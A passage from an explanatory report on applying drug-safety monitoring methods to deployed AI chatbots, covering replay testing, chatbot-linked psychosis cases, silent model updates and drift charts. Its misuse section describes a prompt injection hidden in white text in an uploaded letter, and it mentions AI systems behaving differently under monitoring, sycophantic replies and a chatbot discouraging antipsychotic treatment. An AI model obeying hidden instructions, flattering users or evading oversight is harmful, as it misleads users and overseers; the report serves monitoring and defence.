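They will usually have to, because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, but some variation can remain even at zero. Ha and colleagues had language models grade each drug-event pair five times at temperature zero. Agreement between runs, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.73 to 0.92 depending on the model and the instructions.

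The formula for spotting a rare side effect in a trial also works for replays. If a failure occurs in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 20 replays is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Reaching 95% takes 59 replays. One correct replay is therefore very little evidence for closing a complaint.

Suppose the insurer's staff replay the knee scan conversation 20 times in each of four versions.

| Version | Wrong answers in 20 replays |
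|---|---|
| As recorded, with last year's booklet | 20 |
| This year's booklet instead | 0 |
| Both booklets together | 7 |
| Last year's booklet, plus an instruction to check its date | 3 |

The old booklet and the missing instruction both explain the error. Replacing the booklet removes the error, and the instruction would have prevented most of the wrong answers. Ablation can identify several changes that would have helped, but it doesn't show how much each cause contributed. The third row also shows the problem with a tempting repair, adding the new booklet to the library without removing the old one.

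The 20 clean replays in the second row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. If the original failure had occurred in only 5% of runs, 20 clean replays would have been only weak evidence of a repair, because there would be a 36% chance of seeing them even if nothing had changed.

### The links that replay cannot test

Several more steps came between the old booklet and the €1,400 bill. The search tool had to pick the wrong document, so staff should also run the search separately. In the replays above, they supplied the document by hand, which tests what the model did with it but not why the search returned it. The model and its instructions then turned the document into an answer, and replay is a good way to test that step.

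Staff can easily forget to check the interface. The chat window may have hidden a line such as "please confirm before booking" below the edge of the son's phone screen. A text-only replay would include the line, and staff would wrongly conclude that the member had seen it. They need to use a similar phone to open the version of the page that was live on 4 March.

Staff can't replay the member's decision to see what she would have done on 4 March with a correct answer. The best evidence is her account and what she did at the time. She declined the clinic's offer to request approval, and the clinic may have a note of that. Staff also need to know whether the insurer would have granted approval. If so, the wrong answer cost her €1,400. If not, a correct answer might have led her to skip the scan or pay for it knowingly, so the harm would be different.

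Group figures help a little. In the earlier invented comparison, the insurer refused claims from 3% of members who had asked the chatbot and 1.5% of those who had phoned. Even if the chatbot caused the whole difference, about half of the refusals among its users would have happened anyway. If staff knew nothing else about a refused member, the chance that the chatbot was responsible would be roughly 50%. The chance is much higher for this member because she turned down an offer that would have prevented the refusal.

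Finally, nobody checked the answer before she acted on it. Staff can test whether a check would have worked by mixing the transcript with ordinary ones and giving them all to a claims specialist who doesn't know the case. If the specialist also misses the error, a human check would not have been much protection.

### A hard case: psychosis after long chatbot use

The reliance problem is worst when the harm is a mental health crisis. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional, "Ms. A", who had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder but no history of psychosis. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o. Among other things, she asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

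She spent another sleepless night with the chatbot and pressed it for more. It warned her that it could never replace him, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy. Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with him. She recovered on antipsychotic medication and went home after seven days. Three months later the delusions returned, and she went back to hospital for three days.

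The delusions followed the chatbot use within days, ended while she was in hospital and came back after she resumed chatting. This timing seems to implicate the chatbot, but each change also coincided with changes in her medication or sleep. Before the first episode she was taking a prescription stimulant and had hardly slept. In hospital the doctors withheld the stimulant and gave her antipsychotics. Before the second episode her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had again slept badly because of air travel.

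The relapse is hard to interpret even apart from the confounding. By then ChatGPT had moved her to a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. If the suspected cause is chatbot use, the rechallenge was positive, but if it is a chatbot endorsing delusions, she fell ill again with little exposure. Staff have to decide which cause they are assessing before they can judge the case.

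The Naranjo questionnaire was not meant for chatbots, but scoring the first episode with it shows which evidence is in doubt. The event came after the exposure (+2), there were other possible causes (−1) and doctors observed it directly (+1). Under the scale's rules, recovery on another treatment and an ambiguous relapse score 0. The total is 2, or "possible". A generous scorer who counts the recovery (+1) and the relapse (+2) gets 5, or "probable".

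Pierre and colleagues say that the second admission supports the view that the chatbot's role was more coincidental than causal. But they also conclude from the logs before the first admission that the chatbot clearly played a "facilitating or mediating role" in forming the delusions. Both can be true if sleep loss and other factors had already started the psychosis and the chatbot then shaped and strengthened it, which seems the most natural reading of the case.

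In other published cases, it is also hard to tell whether the chatbot caused the harm. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested over three months that she had supernatural powers. She also had a probable viral infection and a family history of mood disorder, and she drank highly caffeinated energy drinks. Doctors later diagnosed bipolar disorder. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old whose doctors had diagnosed psychosis weeks before he began to spend most evenings with an AI chatbot. Heavy chatbot use can't have started his illness, though it may have made it worse.

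Sometimes a narrower causal question can be answered with more confidence. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol and sleeping about five hours in six nights. Shah and Morrin, who had his full chatbot transcript, consider the drugs the more likely cause and call the chatbot's contribution speculative. But ChatGPT discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic olanzapine, and he gave its advice as a reason for refusing olanzapine in the emergency department. The evidence that the chatbot contributed to that refusal is much stronger than the evidence that it contributed to the psychosis. Even so, he declined olanzapine again weeks after his care team first restricted his chatbot use, so he may have had reasons of his own.

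The same patient later informally tested a different language model with the same prompt, and it advised him to see a doctor. This suggests that the original model played a part, but he doesn't mention repeating the test or including the earlier conversation, which may matter a great deal. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) argues that mental health risk in chatbot use builds up over days or weeks and rarely appears at a single tipping point. Replaying one alarming message could therefore miss the problem.

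Replaying the whole conversation doesn't fully solve the problem either. If staff replace one of the chatbot's replies with a more cautious one, the user's recorded next message no longer answers it, and nobody knows what she would have written instead. *DelusionEval* (2026) calls for tests on long conversations that reflect realistic use by vulnerable people. Such tests can show how a model tends to behave in these conversations, but not what effect it had on a particular person.

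### What the case series can and cannot establish

Larger collections of cases haven't yet settled the general question. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients in behavioural health care at Vanderbilt and found 28 whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis. They sorted these cases by the chatbot's apparent role. In 18 cases it amplified existing symptoms, in six it was the object of the delusions and in three it set off symptoms in a previously healthy person. The raters agreed on 83% of these labels. Raters who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 47%, so the kappa was probably near 0.7, which is respectable by the standards of drug safety.

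Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients whose chatbot use was neutral. People may be most vulnerable early in the illness, or clinicians may question new patients more closely about what they have been doing. Bergson and colleagues worked from clinicians' notes. They list ascertainment bias among their limitations and say that their design "cannot establish causation".

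A Danish team screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, the team stresses that the study doesn't document a direct causal relationship, and attributes part of the rise in such records to greater staff awareness.

Conversation logs add detail but don't settle the direction of causation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. Declarations of romantic interest and claims by the chatbot to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. Such messages might prolong conversations, or they might emerge once people have talked for a long time, and the logs are consistent with both. The study also has no unharmed users for comparison.

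*Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review, concludes that no reported case has established that interacting with AI caused a person's delusions. It leaves open whether AI triggered the illness, amplified it or merely became part of its content. This lack of proof shouldn't reassure anyone much, because individual drug cases rarely prove causation either. "Possible" is a common verdict in drug safety, and a deployer should expect to record it often.

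### The skills that causal judgement requires

Staff need to come up with rival explanations, preferably before the first replay, because people tend to stop looking once a replay confirms their favourite theory. For the knee scan, they might write down that the booklet was out of date, that the model misread a correct booklet, that the son's question was ambiguous, and that the member would have skipped approval anyway. They also need to note what evidence would count against each explanation. For a mental health case, the most useful tool is probably a dated timeline of symptoms, sleep, medicines, drug use and conversations. It would have shown that the 19-year-old's psychosis came before his heavy chatbot use.

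Designing replays takes some technical skill and a good deal of discipline. Staff should keep the recorded documents fixed, change one component at a time and base the number of runs on the failure rate they want to detect. They should also decide beforehand what counts as a wrong answer, and ask a colleague who doesn't know which version produced the answers to judge them. Someone who hopes the repair has worked can easily read a vague reply as correct.

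Staff have to save the evidence before anyone repairs anything. Deleting the old booklet on the afternoon of the complaint protects other members, but unless someone kept a copy, staff can no longer reproduce the fault. The supplier may also change the model, so staff should replay serious cases the same day. They can also ask the member for screenshots and the clinic for its notes. Pierre and colleagues, and Shah and Morrin, had the conversations themselves, so they could say much more about the chatbot's role than a clinician's note would have allowed.

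The last skill is stating how confident staff are in each link of the causal chain. A single verdict on the knee scan case would hide that staff know some parts much better than others. They could write that the old booklet almost certainly produced the wrong answer, that the answer probably led the member to skip approval, and that they can't yet say whether the insurer would have approved the scan, because no doctor has reviewed it.

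Assessors can practise as the experts in Ha and colleagues' study did, by grading a few old cases separately, arguing about the differences and then grading new ones. They can also count how often each person uses each grade. If one assessor calls nearly everything "possible", that probably reflects habit more than the cases.

Software can help with the first sorting. Ha and colleagues' best set-up, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the experts' category in about 80% of assessments. It did well at the ends of the scale but poorly on "possible" cases, which most need a careful assessor. Ha and colleagues advise against letting such models decide alone. Newer models may do better.

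## Where AI systems differ from drugs

The argument for using drug safety methods on AI is that they work for medicines and that deployed AI resembles medicines in the ways that matter. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), which reports on an interdisciplinary workshop, notes that participants often compared AI with drugs. It describes the comparison as a useful heuristic but cautions that a drug usually has a stable composition, while an AI system changes and depends on its surroundings.

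The argument needs at least five premises:

1. The product stays the same long enough for people to learn about it.
2. One user's harm is informative about another's.
3. The product doesn't react to being observed, and nobody is trying to make it fail.
4. Harm shows in an identifiable person.
5. The people who monitor the product can find out what it contains.

The insurer's chatbot does not fully meet any of the five premises, though most tablets meet them all. Some medicines also fall short, and the best defence of the analogy is that drug safety staff have learned to cope with them.

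### Products that change under the same name

A tablet sold in March has the same composition as one sold in October, so reports about the two can be combined. An AI supplier, however, can change a product and keep its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects what users see. The provider may change the model itself, its standing instructions, its safety filters, its search tools or the rules that decide which model handles each request. Even disclosed changes can be hard to follow. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

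Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for undisclosed changes to AI models from the outside. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to models at 189 access points run by ten companies and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to the most likely first words of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over 24 requests and flagged only jumps far outside the usual range.

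The method found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per access point per year. If changes come at random, a deployer using one access point has about a 58% chance of at least one suspected change in a year. But the risk is uneven, as OpenAI's 19 access points had no suspected changes, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The method also can't tell a new model from new hardware.

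An AI model's behaviour can change in ways that matter for safety while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025, both run through the programming interface under the same model name. Each test simulated a user drifting into delusional or conspiratorial ideas and scored the replies for harmful behaviour, such as flattery, and helpful behaviour, such as pushback. In August, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one, and by October the ratio had reversed. Results for the older GPT-4o were about the same both times, so a difference in method is a less likely explanation. However, the comparison used only 14 prompts, and a different team ran the August test.

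Influenza vaccines are the best example from drug safety of monitoring a product that keeps changing, because manufacturers reformulate them nearly every year to match the circulating viruses. EU regulators ask manufacturers to watch the first recipients of each season's vaccine closely. In 2010 Australia suspended flu vaccination of young children after an unusual number had convulsions with fever, and investigators traced the excess to one manufacturer's vaccine for that season. Monitoring can work for a changing product if everyone knows when it changes. The insurer can do the same by reading more conversations in the first days of each new version. This approach fails when nobody announces the update, and ten releases in nineteen months leave less time to learn about each version than one vaccine a year does.

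Batches of biological medicines, which come from living cells or organisms, can differ slightly. EU rules therefore ask people who report suspected side effects to give the brand name and batch number, so that staff can see whether cases cluster in one batch. Replicate, which runs other developers' AI models for customers, similarly identifies each model by a code calculated from its files, so a customer can later confirm that the files are identical. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at the other companies in their sample. Customers of those companies have to trust the supplier to change the version label whenever the model changes, as drug manufacturers change the batch number for every batch.

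### Detecting drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's performance or in the conditions in which people use it. An unannounced update can cause drift, and so can a new plan year, which can make an unchanged chatbot's answers outdated.

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) adapts methods from industrial quality control. Every process varies somewhat by chance, and these methods aim to detect variation that has a new cause. A control chart plots a number over time with the limits of its normal range, and a value outside them raises an alarm.

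Suppose the insurer's staff read 400 conversations about scans each week and normally find four wrong rules. A simple chart raises an alarm above ten, which is the average plus three standard deviations (4 + 3 × √4). False alarms would occur about once in seven years. But if the error rate doubled, the chart would take more than five weeks on average to raise an alarm, because most weekly counts would still be ten or fewer.

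A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects small, lasting increases sooner because it adds up the weekly excesses:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − 6)

Here x_t is the number of errors in week *t*, and 6 is halfway between the usual 4 and the 8 that staff want to detect. If the weekly counts are 4, 7, 8, 7 and 9, the sum runs 0, 1, 3, 4, 7. An alarm set at 7 goes off in the fifth week, even though no weekly count exceeded the simple chart's limit of ten. This setting detects a doubling after about four weeks on average and gives a false alarm about once in 15 years, provided the errors are independent.

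Staff often learn the true outcome only after a delay, as when a bill arrives two months after the conversation. Feng and colleagues point out that charts of the inputs avoid this delay. The insurer could chart the share of conversations about scans without judging whether the answers were right. Staff can also foresee some drift by reading their own company's announcements.

A more direct test is to put the same stored questions to the old and new versions. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, proposes a simple statistic for this:

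D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

The function *g* gives the type of outcome for a request *x*, such as answering, declining or passing the user to a person. If 20 of 500 stored questions lead to a different type of outcome after an update, D is 4%. Some of the 20 changes may be improvements, so staff have to read the responses.

Some differences between the old and new versions of a model may be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT models in which the same version gave inconsistent results 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. Staff should therefore run the old version twice before attributing a difference to the new one. A statistic that records only whether the model answers also misses changes in what the answers say. It would count both "You need approval" and "you don't need approval" as answers, so staff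 must check separately whether the answers are correct.

### One flaw, many users

A rare drug reaction usually depends on something in the patient, so cases appear one at a time and doctors learn a little about the risk from each, whereas a software flaw can reach every user on the same day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the flattering GPT-4o update. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks included no test for flattery, and OpenAI went ahead. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

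A clean record is less reassuring when a single bad update can harm many people at once. Suppose the chatbot harms an average of 100 members a month. If the harms are independent, nearly every month will have between 70 and 130, and a large enough sample will reveal them. If harm instead comes only from bad updates, which occur in one month out of 100 and affect 1% of that month's million conversations, the average is still 100 a month. But the chance of a whole year without harm is 0.99^12, or 89%, so a good year is weak evidence that the next update will be safe.

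One user's experience can also be a poor guide to another's. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an error in August 2025 that sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, 16% in the worst hour. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. Two other bugs overlapped with this one. Early complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August.

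According to Balendran and colleagues, how well a drug's results carry over to new patients depends mainly on the patients, while an AI system's results also depend on workflows, operating conditions and other software. A failure at another insurer using the same model may never occur at this insurer, because it gives the model different instructions.

The closest parallel in drug safety to a faulty AI update is a contaminated batch, which can harm many patients quickly. The insurer can look for sudden increases in cases, as the algorithm that Pinheiro and colleagues tested at EMA does, and group its cases by version. But an update can reach everyone in a day, while a batch takes time to distribute and reaches only some patients. The supplier can also sometimes reverse an update just as quickly, so the insurer gains more from acting fast than from collecting further cases. If a replay produces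 the same wrong answer every time, staff learn nothing more about the cause from the twentieth complaint, though it does identify another member who needs help.

### Misuse and attacks

In ordinary use, nobody tries to make a tablet fail, but people soon try to manipulate a public chatbot. Suppose the insurer's chatbot can read letters that members upload. A dishonest clinic could add a line of white text on a white background telling the chatbot to confirm approval for a scan. The member would see a normal letter, and in the log the chatbot would appear to have made a strange mistake.

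Attackers may also work inside the supplier or the deployer. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran with altered instructions on the social network X. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update, but the effect on people who read the answers was the same.

A trick that makes an AI system fail once in a million random conversations causes failures far more often once someone publishes it and attackers use it deliberately. The past failure rate then no longer predicts the future rate. Some AI systems also behave differently when they detect monitoring, or interfere with it, so good behaviour under observation is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a drug.

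Drug safety has experience with misuse. Since 2012, EU rules have counted harm from overdose, abuse and medication errors as adverse reactions, so staff collect those reports too. That experience is useful for monitoring chatbots, which members may use in ways nobody planned, such as asking a coverage assistant whether chest pain can wait. Detection is less reliable, though, and the algorithm tested at EMA missed most of the medication errors.

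Experience from drug safety surveillance covers attacks on other people less well. In 1982 someone put cyanide into Tylenol capsules in Chicago shops, and seven people died. The response was a police investigation, a national recall and tamper-evident packaging. Reports helped reveal the poisonings, but the skills that prevented more of them came from outside pharmacovigilance.

### Harm without an identifiable victim

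A case report begins with an affected person, but some AI harms are spread so thinly that there may be no such person to find. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who ask how an incident system could record harm that is spread across thousands of people and perhaps unobservable in any one of them. For example, OpenAI says its flattering update produced replies that validated doubts and fuelled anger, but most of the people who received them probably never thought of themselves as harmed.

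Differences in how an AI system treats groups are also hard to see in single cases. Suppose the chatbot mentions the right to appeal to 60% of members who write fluently and to 40% of those who don't. No single transcript would look wrong, because many good answers don't mention appeals, so staff would have to compare the two groups to find the harm.

A similar problem has arisen in drug safety. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor had little reason to connect one patient's heart attack with the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx). A placebo-controlled trial showed that the drug roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2004. Comparing groups can reveal harm that no case report would, and the insurer can make similar comparisons with its claims data.

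This kind of monitoring works only if someone records the outcome. Hospitals record heart attacks and the insurer records refused claims, but nobody records that a member became a little more suspicious of her doctor after a month of agreeable replies from an AI system.

### Not knowing what the product contains

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine use dated or otherwise versioned model labels, and seven publish numerical safety results. Only Anthropic names the exact version it evaluated, and none offers outsiders a way to check that the model now in use is the one in the safety report. One person did the scoring from public sources, and a co-author audited the evidence. The scores measure public disclosure, so a zero doesn't mean a company has no internal controls.

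The same model can also behave differently depending on which company runs it. Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own interface doesn't have. Lower numerical precision can also affect a model's answers, but of seven such hosting companies, only Together AI states the precision at which it runs each model.

When Chauvin and colleagues contacted four companies about suspected changes, two never replied and two said they couldn't share details. Notices of known problems can also lack detail at first. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice from 27 October, opened with a list of three affected services and a statement that the company was investigating. A deployer reading it that morning would have learned that something might be wrong, but not whether to distrust its chatbot's answers.

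Contracts can limit independent testing. Six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through clauses on competing products that could plausibly cover it. An insurer that tests its own chatbot probably wouldn't breach a clause on competing products, but someone should read the contract before staff publish any results.

Defenders of the analogy reply that medicine also manages without full knowledge. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades while researchers revised their account of how it works, and *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* points out that researchers can show a treatment is effective without understanding its mechanism. Staff can likewise count a language model's mistakes without understanding how it works inside. But this doesn't solve the problem of identifying the product. A pharmacist who can't explain how paracetamol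 works still knows that the tablet contains 500 milligrams of it, and a laboratory can check, whereas the insurer may not know whether two complaints concern the same product.

### Reliability, security and aviation

Software reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, could argue that pharmacovigilance is the wrong starting point. They would say that drug safety staff study harm so closely because they can't undo a dose. The operator of an online service can release a new version to a small "canary" group, compare the results with the old version and switch back at the first sign of trouble, before anyone has proved the cause. Engineers also set an "error budget", the number of errors they will tolerate in a given period. If the insurer tolerated one wrong rule per 1,000 conversations about scans, its budget would be 20 a month. At 200 a month, it would use up that budget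 in three days, and the team would stop all other changes until the answers improved.

This approach manages changes to the product instead of assuming it stays the same, and it limits failures that would otherwise reach everyone at once. But it depends on measuring the right thing. Anthropic was already using canary groups in 2025, and its evaluations still missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, warns that tools that track only errors and response times can't detect drift in quality. In its example, a travel assistant gets a quiet update and starts ignoring an instruction to list non-stop flights first. The system doesn't crash, and weeks may pass before anyone notices the pattern.

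Security teams assume that somebody is trying to break in. They see no sense in waiting for enough cases to calculate a ratio, because the attacker will repeat whatever worked. They contain the problem first, for example by switching off document uploads, and then investigate, remove the weakness, restore the service and review what happened. This approach corrects the assumption in drug safety that nobody wants the product to fail, but it is less useful when the cause is an old booklet rather than an intruder. The border between security weaknesses and other harmful behaviour is also unclear in practice. A participant in one of the workshops run by Rao and colleagues didn't know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a traditional security weakness.

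Aviation specialists would object to waiting for a victim, because crashes are too rare to learn much from, while near misses are plentiful and often have the same causes. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, controllers and others. To encourage people to report their own mistakes, NASA removes the names, and the aviation authority generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. Health care has begun to adopt this approach for AI. According to *ClinGuard* (2026), guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI includes voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events.

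Near-miss reporting does not require harm to an identifiable person. At the insurer, it would encourage the employee who forgot to replace the booklet, and who knows the most about that mistake, to report it. But it depends on someone noticing the problem. A pilot knows when another plane came too close, but a member who receives a wrong rule usually doesn't know it is wrong.

Skills from the three fields cannot make a supplier disclose what it has changed, which is a matter for contracts and the law. Specialists in these fields also have less experience than drug safety staff with harm that appears months later and that only the injured person can describe. A deployer would do best to use case reports and causal assessment from drug safety, change management from reliability engineering, and attack response from security.

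### Skills that pharmacovigilance does not teach

Version control means keeping a dated record of every change and being able to restore the previous state. For the chatbot, the record has to cover the model, the instructions, the documents, the connected tools and the website. It should also include outside events that make old content wrong. If the record had listed the new plan rules on 1 January but no new booklet, it would have exposed the scan problem before the first complaint.

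Once staff have traced a reported wrong answer to the old booklet, they can search the logs for every conversation since January in which the search tool returned it, and so find members who never complained. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes systematic records of AI use in medicine, with software that sorts them and alerts human reviewers, much as cybersecurity teams monitor networks. To analyse logs, staff need to join records from different systems, account for differences between the systems' clocks and notice when an expected record is missing.

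Change testing is the skill deployers are most likely to leave to the supplier. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track drift while the organisations using their products monitor workflow and user safety. That division works only if developers pass on what they find, and even then they can't test for an insurer's approval rules. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that deployers write down what the system must do, group their test questions by type of risk, and adopt an update only if every group passes. Without separate groups, an improvement in tone could hide a decline in accuracy.

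In their own small trial, they put 25 programming prompts to several Claude models by hand, three to five times each, and found that answers to tasks with strict output formats changed most between versions. One function passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, which they took as a hint that the model had changed without notice. But a fault that occurs in a fifth of runs would go unseen in five runs about a third of the time, so the difference could plausibly be chance. The insurer could run 50 questions on approval rules five times each. Even if all 250 answers were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%. The test protects members only if the insurer can refuse the update, and just five of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall scored document a way to stay on a fixed version.

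Monitoring staff need to know enough about security to recognise a possible attack, but they don't need to be security engineers. Warning signs include a burst of nearly identical conversations, an uploaded letter that produces an answer unrelated to its visible text, and a user who keeps asking the chatbot to ignore its instructions. Staff should save the evidence, know whom to call, and keep the details of a working attack out of widely shared case notes.

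Questioning a supplier is easiest before the contract is signed. Useful questions include:

- Which exact version will answer our members, and how long can we keep it?
- Which changes do you announce, how far ahead, and which do you make without notice?
- Do filters, routing or numerical precision change separately from the model?
- Will you tell us if other customers report the same failure?
- May we test the system regularly and share the results with a regulator?

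Staff should write down the answers, including refusals, and put the important ones into the contract. They should also expect the supplier to ask them questions. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy controls kept its engineers from examining many of the problem conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. A supplier in that position can do much more with the exact conversation, the time, the version and the results of twenty replays than with a complaint that the chatbot has become worse.

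## From signal to decision: reporting duties and the authority to act

The insurer's staff suspect that the chatbot is quoting an out-of-date rule about scans. Someone has to decide whether to leave it running while colleagues investigate, and whom to tell. In drug safety, the law sets out who assesses a signal and how fast a company must report, so less depends on which staff are on duty.

### How a regulator handles a signal

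In the EU, whoever finds a signal starts by validating it, which means checking that the evidence justifies further analysis. They read the reports, look for obvious alternative explanations and check whether the product information already covers the reaction. The lead regulator for that medicine then has 30 days to confirm or reject the signal. Confirmed signals go to EMA's safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC).

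PRAC gives priority to harms that are severe or irreversible and to drugs that many people take. For the assessment it can ask the company for all its data, and it also considers trials, health records and laboratory work. It may then recommend routine monitoring alone, a new entry in the product information, a letter to doctors, limits on who can take the drug or, in the worst cases, withdrawal.

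Whether a drug stays on the market depends on its benefit as well as its harm. A cancer drug that damages some patients' hearts may stay on the market because it prolongs many lives. Picato treated a skin condition that has other treatments, so a possible link to skin cancer was enough to end its use.

### Semaglutide and a rare eye condition

Non-arteritic anterior ischaemic optic neuropathy (NAION) is a loss of blood flow to the optic nerve that can cause sudden loss of sight, usually in one eye. The Danish Medicines Agency received its first report of NAION as a suspected reaction to semaglutide in July 2024. It had 19 reports by 10 December, according to its *Suspicion of rare eye condition from Ozempic use to be investigated further* (2024). The agency considered these reports and the earlier studies too weak to amount to a signal.

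It had good reason to hesitate, because diabetes and obesity raise the risk of NAION and are also the main reasons for taking semaglutide. Two studies of national health registers then strengthened the suspicion. *Once-weekly semaglutide doubles the five-year risk of nonarteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy* (Grauslund, Taha and colleagues, 2024) covered 424,152 Danes with type 2 diabetes, a quarter of whom took Ozempic, a brand of semaglutide. The other study used Danish and Norwegian registers and included about 61,000 people on the drug.

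On 16 December the agency announced that it would ask PRAC to assess both studies. EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 13-16 January 2025* (2025) reports that PRAC opened a review in January 2025, although two other recent studies had found no increased risk. The manufacturer, Novo Nordisk, had to submit all its data on the condition.

PRAC reached its conclusion in June. EMA's *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025) says that semaglutide roughly doubles the risk in adults with type 2 diabetes, or about one extra case for every 10,000 people who take it for a year. Patients who suddenly lose vision should contact a doctor without delay, and those with confirmed NAION should stop the drug, but everyone else can continue. Novo Nordisk disagreed that the drug was a likely cause, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's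 *Eye disorder is a ‘very rare’ side effect of weight-loss drugs*. The product information still changed on 30 September, 14 or 15 months after the first Danish report. By then Denmark had 32 reports, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect* (2025).

PRAC acted before anyone had proved that semaglutide causes NAION. *The science of safety*, a 2026 review, notes that none of the studies it covers could establish causation, since people who take the drug may have more risk factors. Estimates of the increase in risk also range from 1.26 to 6.84 times in the studies that *Semaglutide-associated risk of nonarteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy* collected. But a warning does little harm if it is unnecessary, and it may save someone's sight if the link is real. Withdrawing the drug would have done far more harm, because semaglutide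 substantially reduces the risk of heart disease and strokes in people with diabetes.

PRAC also had to decide whom to warn. The Danish register studies covered people with diabetes, but 17 of the 32 Danish reports concerned Wegovy, the weight-loss version. The committee extended the warning to all semaglutide medicines.

The term "very rare" is open to question. It means that a side effect occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 people, but the estimate of one extra case per 10,000 is for a single year of treatment. If the extra risk stays constant, five years of use would add about one case per 2,000 people.

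Britain's regulator, the MHRA, followed with a warning in February 2026, when it had even fewer reports. Its *Semaglutide (Wegovy, Ozempic and Rybelsus)* lists three reports suggestive of NAION up to August 2025, against roughly 10.2 million packs dispensed over five years. If a pack lasts four weeks, that is about 780,000 years of treatment, and the EMA estimate would predict about 78 extra cases. So either most cases went unreported or the true risk is lower than the EMA thinks. The three reports can't show which, but the MHRA's expert group agreed to the warning while noting that the published evidence conflicts.

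### The qualified person

Every company with an EU authorisation for a medicine must have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance. This person must live and work in the EU and always be available to the company. Regulators can reach them around the clock, and the company must arrange a deputy to cover absences.

Under EU rules, the qualified person needs adequate theoretical and practical knowledge of pharmacovigilance, but no particular degree. Anyone in the role who isn't a doctor must have documented support from someone with medical training. Every qualified person also needs access to experts in fields such as epidemiology and statistics. Small companies can contract the role out.

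The company must make sure the qualified person hears about new safety concerns and has an overview of the safety of all its products. The qualified person controls the document that describes the company's pharmacovigilance system and must have enough authority to influence how the system performs. They usually can't withdraw a medicine on their own. But the company has a legal duty to tell regulators about anything that could change the balance of benefit and risk, so managers can't legally keep such a problem quiet.

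An insurer doesn't need such an elaborate role for one chatbot, but it could still appoint a named person with a deputy, full access to the records and a way to act outside office hours.

### Deadlines and the EU's AI Act

In the EU, a company must report a serious suspected reaction within 15 days, even if the label already mentions it. It has 90 days to report non-serious reactions that occur in the EU. The clock starts when anyone working for the company has the four minimum elements of a case report, so a sales representative who forgets to pass on a doctor's remark uses up some of the 15 days.

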